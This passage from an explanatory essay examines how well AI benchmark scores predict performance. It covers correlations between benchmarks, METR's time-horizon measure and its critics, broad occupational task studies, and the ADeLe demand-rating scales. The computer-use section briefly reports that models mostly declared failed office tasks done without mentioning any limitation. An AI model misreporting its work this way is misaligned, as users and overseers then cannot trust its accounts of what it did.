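| New 1 | 80 | 90 |
| New 2 | 90 | 80 |

Within each generation, the model that scores higher on A scores lower on B, so the correlation is −1. Across all four models, the average score on each benchmark is 55. Multiplying each model's differences from the two averages and adding the products gives 3,500, and the squared differences add up to 3,700 for each benchmark. The pooled correlation is therefore 3,500/3,700, or about 0.95, and the first principal component accounts for 97% of the variance.

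The pooled figure is correct. Someone who knows only that a model scored 85 on A can safely guess that it will do much better on B than a model that scored 25. But someone who used scores on A to choose between the two new models would pick the wrong one for B. Pooled correlations are good evidence that next year's models will beat this year's on both tasks, but they don't help much in choosing among today's models.

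Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data. METR's time-horizon results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and those models would rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark. A test of how well models understand long stories covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

*BenchScope* (2026) found a real case in which the correlation changes sign. It compared scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories. The correlation was about 0.5 across 4,576 models but −0.635 in a selected group of 188. Differences in model size do not explain the reversal, because the correlation in the selected group was still −0.625 after adjusting for size. *BenchScope* suggests that the cause may be how the group was selected or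 how developers trained the models. Selection can easily have this effect. If a group contains only models with similar total scores, as each generation does in the example above, a model that is better on one test has to be worse on another.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, of which 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The first component's share fell to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive. Much of the general factor therefore remained, although a straight line may not remove all of the effect of time, because progress on a benchmark often follows a curve.

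He also divided the models into four periods and analyzed each one separately, using four benchmarks that cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programming problems:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
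| Since September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer argues that the general factor rose while all the developers were training larger models on more data, and fell as they began to specialize. That is plausible, but four models are far too few to establish it, and he says he cannot test the result for this period statistically. Even with seven models, one in twenty shuffled tables had a first component that explained at least 64% of the variance, the same share he found for the last four models.

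He puts more weight on a comparison of the two middle periods that adds a fifth benchmark, GPQA Diamond, which consists of difficult science questions. The first component fell from 92% to 77%. The general factor was clearly larger than chance would produce in both periods, but he did not directly test whether it shrank between them. Each period had only seven models, so one or two unusual ones could account for much of the change.

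Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the five benchmark scores and correlated the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations became negative, and the average was −0.24. He took this as a sign that models gain some skills at the expense of others, but the subtraction itself forces most of this result. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the general factor, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on another. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, whether or not any skill comes at the expense of another.

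After the subtraction, the correlation was still 0.59 between competition mathematics and the science questions, and 0.53 between school arithmetic and programming. This suggests that each pair shares something beyond general ability.

### Size, training data and the choice of tests

Models also differ in size, which developers usually measure by the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Larger models tend to be better at many things, so size can create correlations just as release date can. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor.

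Kearns tried to separate model size from capability. In measurement theory, tests of the same ability should correlate with each other, and they should correlate less with tests of other abilities. If all benchmarks only measure size, they meet the first condition but fail the second. Kearns therefore estimated how well a model of a given size should do on each group of puzzles, subtracted this estimate from the model's actual score, and correlated the remainders. This removed part of the pattern but left most of it, with the average correlation falling from 0.64 to 0.48 and the variance of the largest component falling by about a fifth.

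Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is an illusion created by model size. In a standard factor analysis of the puzzles, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. In a new analysis that included the number of parameters, this dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But the new analysis also transformed the scores, because scores level off near the top and bottom of the scale. When Kearns used the same transformation without including size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. So the transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference.

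A dominant factor can also disappear because of how researchers analyze the data. They often rotate the factors, redrawing the axes to make them easier to interpret. *One Capability or Many?* warns that some rotations spread the general factor over several axes, even though the correlations in the data stay the same.

Adjusting for size or release date can discard real differences in general capability. Among schoolchildren of different ages, reading and arithmetic correlate strongly because older children are better at both. Comparing only children of the same age weakens the correlation, but the older children's skills are still real. Similarly, a larger model may be more capable in general, perhaps partly because of its size. Adjusting for size shows only whether one skill predicts another among models of the same size. An evaluator choosing between models of similar size needs to know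 this, but the unadjusted correlation may be more useful for predicting what a much larger model will do.

Shared training data can also make benchmark scores correlate. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and a developer who adds more text usually covers many subjects at once, which raises many scores together.

Contamination, in which test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, is a more serious version of this problem. It can make skills look more or less closely related, depending on which benchmarks leak. Suppose two benchmarks are uncorrelated, each has a standard deviation of 10 points, and half the models have seen the answers to both, which adds 20 points to each of their scores. The leak raises each benchmark's variance from 100 to 200 and creates a covariance of 100, so the correlation rises from 0 to 100/200, or 0.5.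 If the answers to only one benchmark leak, a true correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.57.

Saturation can also hide a relationship. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between the programming problems and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. MMLU-Pro came out in 2024, when many leading models already scored around 90% on the programming problems, so the result is weak evidence about whether programming and knowledge are related.

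Finally, the general factor depends on which tests researchers include. If Thomson was right, similar benchmarks will appear to measure one ability because they use many of the same components. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology, which cover abstract reasoning, working memory and adapting to a change of rules. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. But for one version of the abstract reasoning test, in which the models had to complete a pattern of shapes in an image, the correlation was just 0.09. This version did correlate at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, although only six models had taken both. With so few models these numbers are rough, but they show how a test can be almost unrelated to the general factor found in the usual benchmarks.

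### One underlying ability or many separate improvements

The general factor, if it is real, has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, a single ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the contingent explanation, a model has many independent abilities that developers have to improve separately. Scores still rise together because developers work on all these abilities to meet customers' demand for models that can do many things.

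In the history of AI, competence on one task has sometimes transferred to others and sometimes not. AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text from the internet, and this made them better than specialized systems at many language tasks.

The essay analyzes the scores behind Epoch's overall index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first principal component accounts for about half the variance. The benchmarks listed in it all have positive, fairly even weights, from 0.19 to 0.30. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch estimated them from the scores of similar models, which can make the data look more orderly than they are.

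A second component was on the borderline of what chance would produce. It gave positive weights to tasks in which a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to vision and very difficult mathematics. The essay calls this component "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five with the lowest all came from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and made no similar effort in mathematics, where its models were not exceptional. The essay treats this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since if the deep explanation alone were true, a developer could not improve one skill without improving the others.

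Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each model's overall index with separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. In most generations, including recent ones, Claude models did better in software engineering than their overall index would suggest. They did worse in mathematics, but that gap may be closing, since it was less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic may have put more work into mathematics, or its progress elsewhere may have carried over, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

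More benchmark scores of the usual kind won't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that scores will rise together. The essay considers other kinds of evidence, including developers' heavy spending on specialized training data for particular industries. They would hardly need this data if any improvement carried over to everything. This is stronger evidence for the contingent explanation than Claudiness is, but it isn't decisive either, because training on the data could still improve many other skills.

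Another approach is to test models on something unusual that no developer has prepared them for. If their scores still follow the general factor, that supports the deep explanation. However, outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure that a task is unusual for the model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which creates a selection effect. The image test with a correlation of 0.09 is weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because most of the ten models found images harder than text in general. The result may reflect trouble seeing the shapes and reveal little about how well the models reason.

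The most direct evidence on why benchmark scores correlate would come from training experiments, or from a developer that stopped working on one skill while it kept improving the others. The neglected skill would keep up if the scores correlate because the skills share an underlying ability, and stall if they correlate only because developers work on many skills at once. The truth may well lie in between, with improvements carrying over mostly to similar tasks.

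The difference between these explanations matters most when inferring competence on tasks that developers ignore. Under the deep explanation, a correlation measured on popular benchmarks should also hold for an obscure office task. Under the contingent explanation, the correlation reflects what developers have chosen to work on, so there is no reason to expect it to extend to a task that no developer has worked on, even one that takes no more time or computation than the others. Epoch AI points out that capabilities could still improve across the board in a contingent world, but only while developers have the resources to work on everything at once.

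### Indices with several abilities

If one number leaves out too much, an index can give each model several. The separate indices for mathematics and software engineering are a simple version, in which someone decides in advance which benchmarks belong together. A more general version extends the item response model. Each system has several abilities, and each task has a weight (w) for each of them. With two abilities, the chance of success is:

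P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁ × ability₁ + w₂ × ability₂ − difficulty)))

If scores depend on a single ability, weighted equally on every benchmark, systems rank in the same order on all of them. That rules out a case where one system is better at visual puzzles and another is better at science questions. Representing that case takes two abilities, with different weights for the puzzles and the science questions.

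In the formula, a strong ability can make up for a weak one, which isn't true of every task. Suppose a system has an ability of 3 in programming and −1 in reading images, and a task has a difficulty of 0 and weights of 1 for both. The sum is 2, so the predicted chance of success is 88%. But if the system has to get through both parts separately, its chance is 95% for the programming and 27% for the images, or about 26% for the whole task. To choose between these predictions, an evaluator has to know how the parts of the task depend on each other.

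Indices like this are also harder to estimate. Mixing the abilities into new ones and changing the weights to match leaves every prediction the same. To get a unique answer, researchers need extra assumptions, for example about which benchmarks depend on only one ability. The problem gets worse when most models have scores on only a few of the benchmarks, because many different sets of abilities can then fit the scores about equally well.

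For a new task, the evaluator needs the task's difficulty and weights as well as the system's abilities. Test results can provide the difficulty and weights once enough systems have tried the task. Before that, someone has to estimate them from the task itself, and the time or computation it requires does not show which abilities it needs.

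## Tasks that take people the same time

METR's time-horizon work is the most direct test of whether tasks that take people the same time are equally hard for AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, found that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. The original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours. Task length is a good guide to a model's success across such a wide range, but a much weaker guide to how it will do on two particular tasks of the same length.

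### From working time to a chance of success

The professionals METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average. They work as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a task length of √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas an ordinary average would give 2.5 hours. About four people attempt a typical task, according to Nguyen and Fithian. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

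Each AI system then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. It is a version of the item response model, with the logarithm of the human time in place of the difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's length and h is the system's time horizon, so P is one half when the two are equal. The logarithm makes every doubling count the same, so going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from four to eight. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It averages roughly 0.6 on METR's original tasks, so each doubling in length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

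If a system has a horizon of two hours, an eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(0.6 × 2)) = 1/(1 + 3.32), or about 23%. On a 30-minute task, which is two doublings shorter, the chance is 77%.

The same curve puts this system's 80% horizon at about 24 minutes and its 98% horizon at about 80 seconds. The 98% figure is not very trustworthy because, as METR explains, the curve has only two adjustable numbers and so cannot fit the top and bottom separately. A system that gets better at very long tasks can even end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because the curve becomes flatter.

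### Repeating a task or trying another

A predicted success rate of 50% could mean that the system has an even chance on every task of that length, or that it always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the others. GPT-5 falls between these two cases on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. It always solved about a third of them, never solved about a third, and solved the rest on some attempts but not others.

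Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on each task in the mixed third. Its chance of success on a randomly chosen task is then:

1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/2

Its chance of succeeding twice in a row on the same task is:

1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 0 = 5/12

Dividing the second by the first gives 5/6, so after one success, GPT-5 has about an 83% chance of succeeding at the same task again. If the evaluator draws a different task of the same length, independently of the first, the chance is still 50%, because the success is evidence that the first task probably suits GPT-5 but not that the new one does.

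Other systems are also consistent from one attempt to the next. Nguyen and Fithian looked at 26 systems and found that a system's repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases (the match with the figure above is a coincidence). They would expect about 60% if a task's length determined the chance of success and attempts were independent.

Repeating one task is therefore a poor way to estimate a model's success rate on tasks of that length. Given GPT-5's pattern of thirds, six attempts at a single task would give an estimate with a typical error of about 42 percentage points, while one attempt at each of six different tasks would reduce the error to about 20 points.

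These calculations assume that the evaluator already knows how GPT-5 does on tasks of this length. With an unfamiliar system, a success also reveals something about its ability. Suppose its horizon is equally likely to be 30 minutes or eight hours. With a slope of 0.6, its chance on a two-hour task is either 23% or 77%, which averages out at 50%. If it succeeds, the probability of the longer horizon rises to 77%, and the chance on a different two-hour task becomes:

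0.77 × 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.23 ≈ 0.64

Success on one task then makes success on another more likely, even if the tasks have only their length in common. The effect shrinks as evidence about the system accumulates and disappears once the system's horizon is known.

### Why longer tasks are harder

The time a task takes people may help predict whether an AI agent can do it, even though the agent works at a different speed, because longer tasks usually have more steps and so more chances for something to go wrong. METR suggests that agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

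The simplest version of this idea gives a different curve. If every minute of human work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, the chance of success halves each time the task grows by one horizon's length, so P = 2^(−t/h). METR credits this observation to the philosopher Toby Ord. For a system with a two-hour horizon, the two curves give:

| Task length | METR's curve, slope 0.6 | Constant risk |
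|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 6% |

METR's curve falls more slowly for long tasks, probably because tasks of the same length vary in their risk of failure. Even if the risk were constant throughout each task, some eight-hour tasks would carry far less risk than others, and those would keep the average success rate up.

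If a task's difficulty for AI depends on how many of its steps build on one another, the time it takes people should be a good measure of difficulty only when it reflects that number. A video can be longer without a question about it requiring more such steps. On one set of video questions, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend, METR calculated that the model's score would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. To check whether long irrelevant stretches were hiding an effect of length, METR also ran OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions for which annotators had marked the relevant parts of each video. The success rate fell by less than one percentage point with each doubling of the relevant footage, and the data were consistent with no effect.

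METR suspects that a question about an hour-long video takes about as many steps to answer as a question about a short one. This is not strong evidence against human time as a measure of task difficulty, because video length was a bad proxy for how long people take. A person can skip around and may need only a few minutes for the hour-long video.

Price fails to predict model success on SWE-Lancer, and this is harder to dismiss. A freelancer's fee should reflect working time, and METR thought the skills were close to those in other software benchmarks, where human time does predict success. METR advises against calculating a "task value horizon" for SWE-Lancer and prefers to report the share of the available money a model earns, or its percentage score.

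### The same length in different fields

In July 2025, METR compared models' time horizons on nine benchmarks. It used published scores and available information about how long the tasks take people to estimate the horizon that would produce each score, and ran almost no new tests. Where only an overall score was available, it assumed a slope of 0.6. It excluded benchmarks on which most models had a slope below 0.25, because human time then predicts success too weakly for a horizon to mean much.

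Horizons for software, science questions and competition mathematics were all between 50 and a little over 200 minutes, and doubled every two to six months. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system, which METR had to assess by a different method, took about 20 months to double.

The 40- to 100-fold gap between software and operating a computer by sight equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind, which is also METR's estimate. In July 2025, a system that could write a two-hour program would probably have failed a two-hour job that involved clicking through a web portal. Its successors might manage that job in 2027 if both fields kept the same pace.

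Part of the gap seems to have come from poor perception and clumsy control. The OSWorld paper, which introduced a computer-use benchmark, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. This can't be the whole explanation, since models also did badly on WebArena, a benchmark that let them read the underlying structure of web pages. Models also lagged on physical work. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with METR's estimate of about two hours for software.

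AI models have since become much better at using computers. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The models saw only screenshots and could act only through the browser, with clicks, keystrokes and similar actions. Several of the leading models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving.

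Perception is still a weakness, though a much smaller one. Most of the points the best models lost were on two tasks that required them to follow a drawn line. For four of the models tested, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong in every attempt. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the model reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

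*OSWorld 2.0* measures accuracy and cost, so it doesn't give a time horizon. GPT-6 Astra's score of 72.6% on its longer workflows implies a horizon of roughly five hours, assuming that the score counts only completed workflows, that the slope is 0.6, and that every workflow took people the median time of 1.6 hours. This is several times shorter than the working week that journalists report for the same model on METR's tasks, but the gap is much smaller than the 40 to 100 times of 2025. If the score includes partial credit, the true horizon is shorter.

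### Thousands of ordinary work tasks

METR's benchmarks cover few occupations. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested a much broader range of work. They started from the US Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks and kept those on which a language model seemed likely to save at least 10% of the time. They turned 6,648 of these into about 12,000 specific assignments, and five of the study's 41 models attempted each one. People with experience in each job estimated how long the assignment would take and rated the answers. An answer succeeded if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits.

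Success depended only slightly on assignment length. The models succeeded 60% of the time overall, and a tenfold increase in length lowered their success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. With METR's slope, the same increase would lower it from 60% to about 17%. In METR's units, the slope here is about 0.08 per doubling of length, roughly a seventh of METR's 0.6.

The slope also differed between types of job. In about half of them, success fell by between 3.5 and 9.7 points for each tenfold increase in task length. In the rest, Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant effect. They conclude that this relationship does not carry over from one field to another. The type of work mattered more than task length, with average success ranging from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the tasks exclude purely physical activities.

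A time horizon is almost meaningless when the slope is flat. The fitted line for all 41 models crosses 50% at about 100 hours, even though many of these models had horizons of minutes or a few hours on METR's software tasks. Raising the success rate near that point by five percentage points would make the horizon more than five times as long, whereas with METR's slope it would lengthen the horizon by about a quarter.

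Differences between the two studies could explain the contrast. METR's tasks require an agent to take many dependent actions, and a computer checks the result. Most of the occupational tasks required a piece of text, which a rater can accept despite flaws, whereas comparable flaws in a program would make it crash. The raters also estimated the task times rather than measuring them, and random errors in those estimates would make the slope look flatter than it is. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that tasks taking people the same time are equally hard for AI. On many kinds of written work, one-hour and ten-hour tasks seem to be about equally hard for AI, while tasks of the same length in different occupations differ in difficulty.

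### Errors in the time scale

Even within software, the time a task takes people can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of that time. In their October 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian allowed any rising curve and found that difficulty was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to METR's line elsewhere. A three-minute task and a 25-minute task are therefore about equally hard for AI on average. It also follows that a system whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

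When tested on groups of related tasks left out of the fitting, the new curve predicted success better than a straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch has little effect on current horizons. But nobody knows whether there is another flat or steep stretch among tasks longer than a day.

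Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each system's ability without converting it into time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability at software tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

A system's time horizon can also change when it is measured on a different set of tasks that take people just as long. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and revised or removed some existing tasks. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new tasks and random noise. According to *How to game the METR plot*, most of the 14 tasks that mattered most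 for the leading systems of 2025 were cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning work, which developers were training their models to do. A model that solved one or two more of these tasks would have a considerably longer horizon, even if it were no better at other tasks that take people as long.

The human times are also uncertain. METR discards failed attempts and treats the average of a few successful ones as exact. It had human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the enlarged set that take eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the horizons with these uncertainties included. Taking failed attempts into account made the horizons 28% to 47% longer. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons'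 doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but it could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which can't be checked from the public data.

An error that affects all the times equally does no harm if an evaluator measures a new task in the same way, but it can distort the prediction if the new task's time comes from a different source, such as a manager's guess. With a slope of 0.6, if the true chance of success is 50%, a time that is wrong by a factor of 2.3 gives a prediction of 33% or 67%.

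### METR's view of its own measure

A main contributor to METR's time-horizon work replied to critics in January 2026 and accepted many of their points. METR does not consider any one model's horizon precise. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and he said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

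He thinks the measure is mainly for estimating how fast AI is improving at software and research tasks. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so a factor-of-two error in one of them hardly affects the trend. He still stood by the findings that horizons had doubled every six to seven months over the long run, and that a simple extension of this trend would reach a month of human work in 2030.

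He also rejected the idea that people can hand a model every task shorter than its time horizon. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, whereas real jobs often depend on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project and cooperation with other people. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests do. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a model that can do one task may fail at another that takes people the same time.

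### Week-long tasks and judgment

Horizons soon grew faster than the old trend. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, noted that the growth from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. By May 2026, METR's tasks could no longer measure the best models well, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

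In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also consider these capabilities harder to measure than before. They added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase every year. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so the exact horizons are uncertain.

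Some of the new tasks call for judgment and have no answer that a computer can check. In one, models designed tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and did not consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's test designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say yet how fast models are improving at them.

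Feedback during training probably explains the difference. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for programming and mathematics, because a computer can check the result immediately. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined and may take months to show. Models have therefore had far more useful practice at programming than at planning research, even when both tasks would take a person a week.

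OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the real tasks its employees give them than on the tasks in METR's original set. Faisal reports that the investor and author Ramez Naam estimated the gap using internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At a success rate of 80%, he put the real-world horizon at about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

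How much such a gap lowers the success rate depends on the slope, which is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose METR's curve predicts 80% success on a task, but the real horizon is 41 times shorter. With METR's slope of 0.6, the actual success rate would be about 14%. With the much flatter slope that Mertens and colleagues found for written office work, it would be about 72%. Estimating how much less reliable a model is at real work therefore requires measuring the slope for that work as well as the ratio between the two horizons.

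## Tasks rated for the same mental demands

Tasks that take people the same amount of time may require quite different abilities, so a more direct way to match tasks is to rate how much of each ability they require. The most thorough attempt is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

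The aim is to forecast success on single questions, and average scores are bad at this. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8% on problems from a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Zhou and colleagues point out that this score gives the same forecast for the competition's easiest and hardest problems.

### Eighteen scales

ADeLe rates each question on 18 scales. Each scale's rubric describes levels 0 to 5 and gives three example questions for each level. Eleven scales cover mental abilities, such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, knowing the limits of one's knowledge, and understanding other people's minds. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life.

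The last two scales measure features that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks and tests. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. Human time is only one of the 18 ratings, so two tasks that take people equally long can differ on the other 17.

Volume has its own scale because benchmark designers often make a question harder by adding more to it. Ten simple additions give more chances for a mistake than one, but they don't require better arithmetic. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

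The levels are meant to be comparable across scales, so that level 3 in logic is as demanding as level 3 in law. Zhou and colleagues started with the knowledge scales, whose levels correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. They noticed that about one person in 10^(L−1) could answer a question at level L, which is one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They applied this rule of thumb to all the scales.

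OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each question on 18 scales. For each rating, it received the question and the scale's rubric, and was told to reason step by step and finish with a whole number from 0 to 5. This produced 289,944 ratings for 16,108 questions. A question's 18 ratings form its demand profile.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose a question describes a shop that ordered 100 lamps and received 90 of them a week late. It asks which of four statements about the shop's right to cancel is correct. The numbers below are invented, and the table leaves out the other scales, where the question demands little:

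| Scale | Question's demand | Model's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Applied sciences (including law) | 4 | 3.4 |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 4.5 |
| Verbal comprehension | 3 | 4.8 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1 | 4.2 |
| Understanding other minds | 0 | 3.9 |

An evaluator measures a model's abilities by testing it on the whole set of rated questions. To find its ability in applied sciences, the evaluator selects the questions on which no other rating is higher than the one for applied sciences, then fits a falling curve to the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 18 abilities form its ability profile.

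The natural sciences curve, fitted to answers to about 3,800 questions, gave Meta's Llama-3.1-405B an ability of 4.3. The model answered 62% of those questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest ones would push that percentage below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change. The estimate also uses only this model's answers, whereas factors derived from benchmark scores depend on which other models are in the sample.

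In the lamp example, the question requires more knowledge of applied sciences than the model has, which suggests both that the model will struggle and why. If the question quoted the relevant law, its demand for legal knowledge might fall to 2, and the model would probably succeed.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model to turn a question's ratings into a probability that the model answers correctly. The predictor uses the 18 ratings and the unguessability, but not the text of the question. It is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. One tree might split the questions first by whether the rating for applied sciences is above 3, then by whether guessing is easy, and so on, down to a small group of questions the model has already tried. If the model got 40% of that group right, the tree forecasts 40%. The forest averages its trees' forecasts.

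Suppose the forecast for the lamp question is 45%. A question about veterinary medicine with the same 19 numbers would also get 45%, because law and medicine both belong to applied sciences. The model's predicted chance of success is the same on both questions, but it can still get one right and the other wrong. If the two outcomes are independent, it will get exactly one right about half the time (2 × 0.45 × 0.55). If both forecasts were 95%, it would do so less than 10% of the time. Matching demands are therefore most informative about a second task when the model is well above or well below what both tasks require.

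### How good the forecasts are

Zhou and colleagues took their questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, most of which were presented at AI conferences in 2024. They tested 15 models, whose overall scores ranged from 10% for OpenAI's old Babbage-002 to 84% for its reasoning model o1.

They judged the forecasts in two ways. The first is the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got right had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Suppose the forecasts were 90%, 70% and 40% for three questions the model got right, and 80% and 30% for two it got wrong. In four of the six possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher forecast, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

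The second is calibration. If a predictor is well calibrated, the model succeeds on about 70% of the questions with a forecast of 70%. To measure the error, one groups questions with similar forecasts and averages the gap between forecast and result, weighting each group by its number of questions:

calibration error = Σ (questions in group / all questions) × |actual success rate − average forecast|

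A predictor needs both a low calibration error and a high AUC. If it predicts the model's average score for every question, its calibration error can be zero, but its AUC is 0.5 because it ranks no question above another.

The study compared the ratings with two predictors that used only the text of the question. One was a small Llama model trained to predict success, and the other was a random forest that used the average of the words' numerical representations. The table gives the AUC, with the calibration error in parentheses. The averages give more weight to the stronger models.

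| Predictor | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Trained Llama model | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |
| Averaged words | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |

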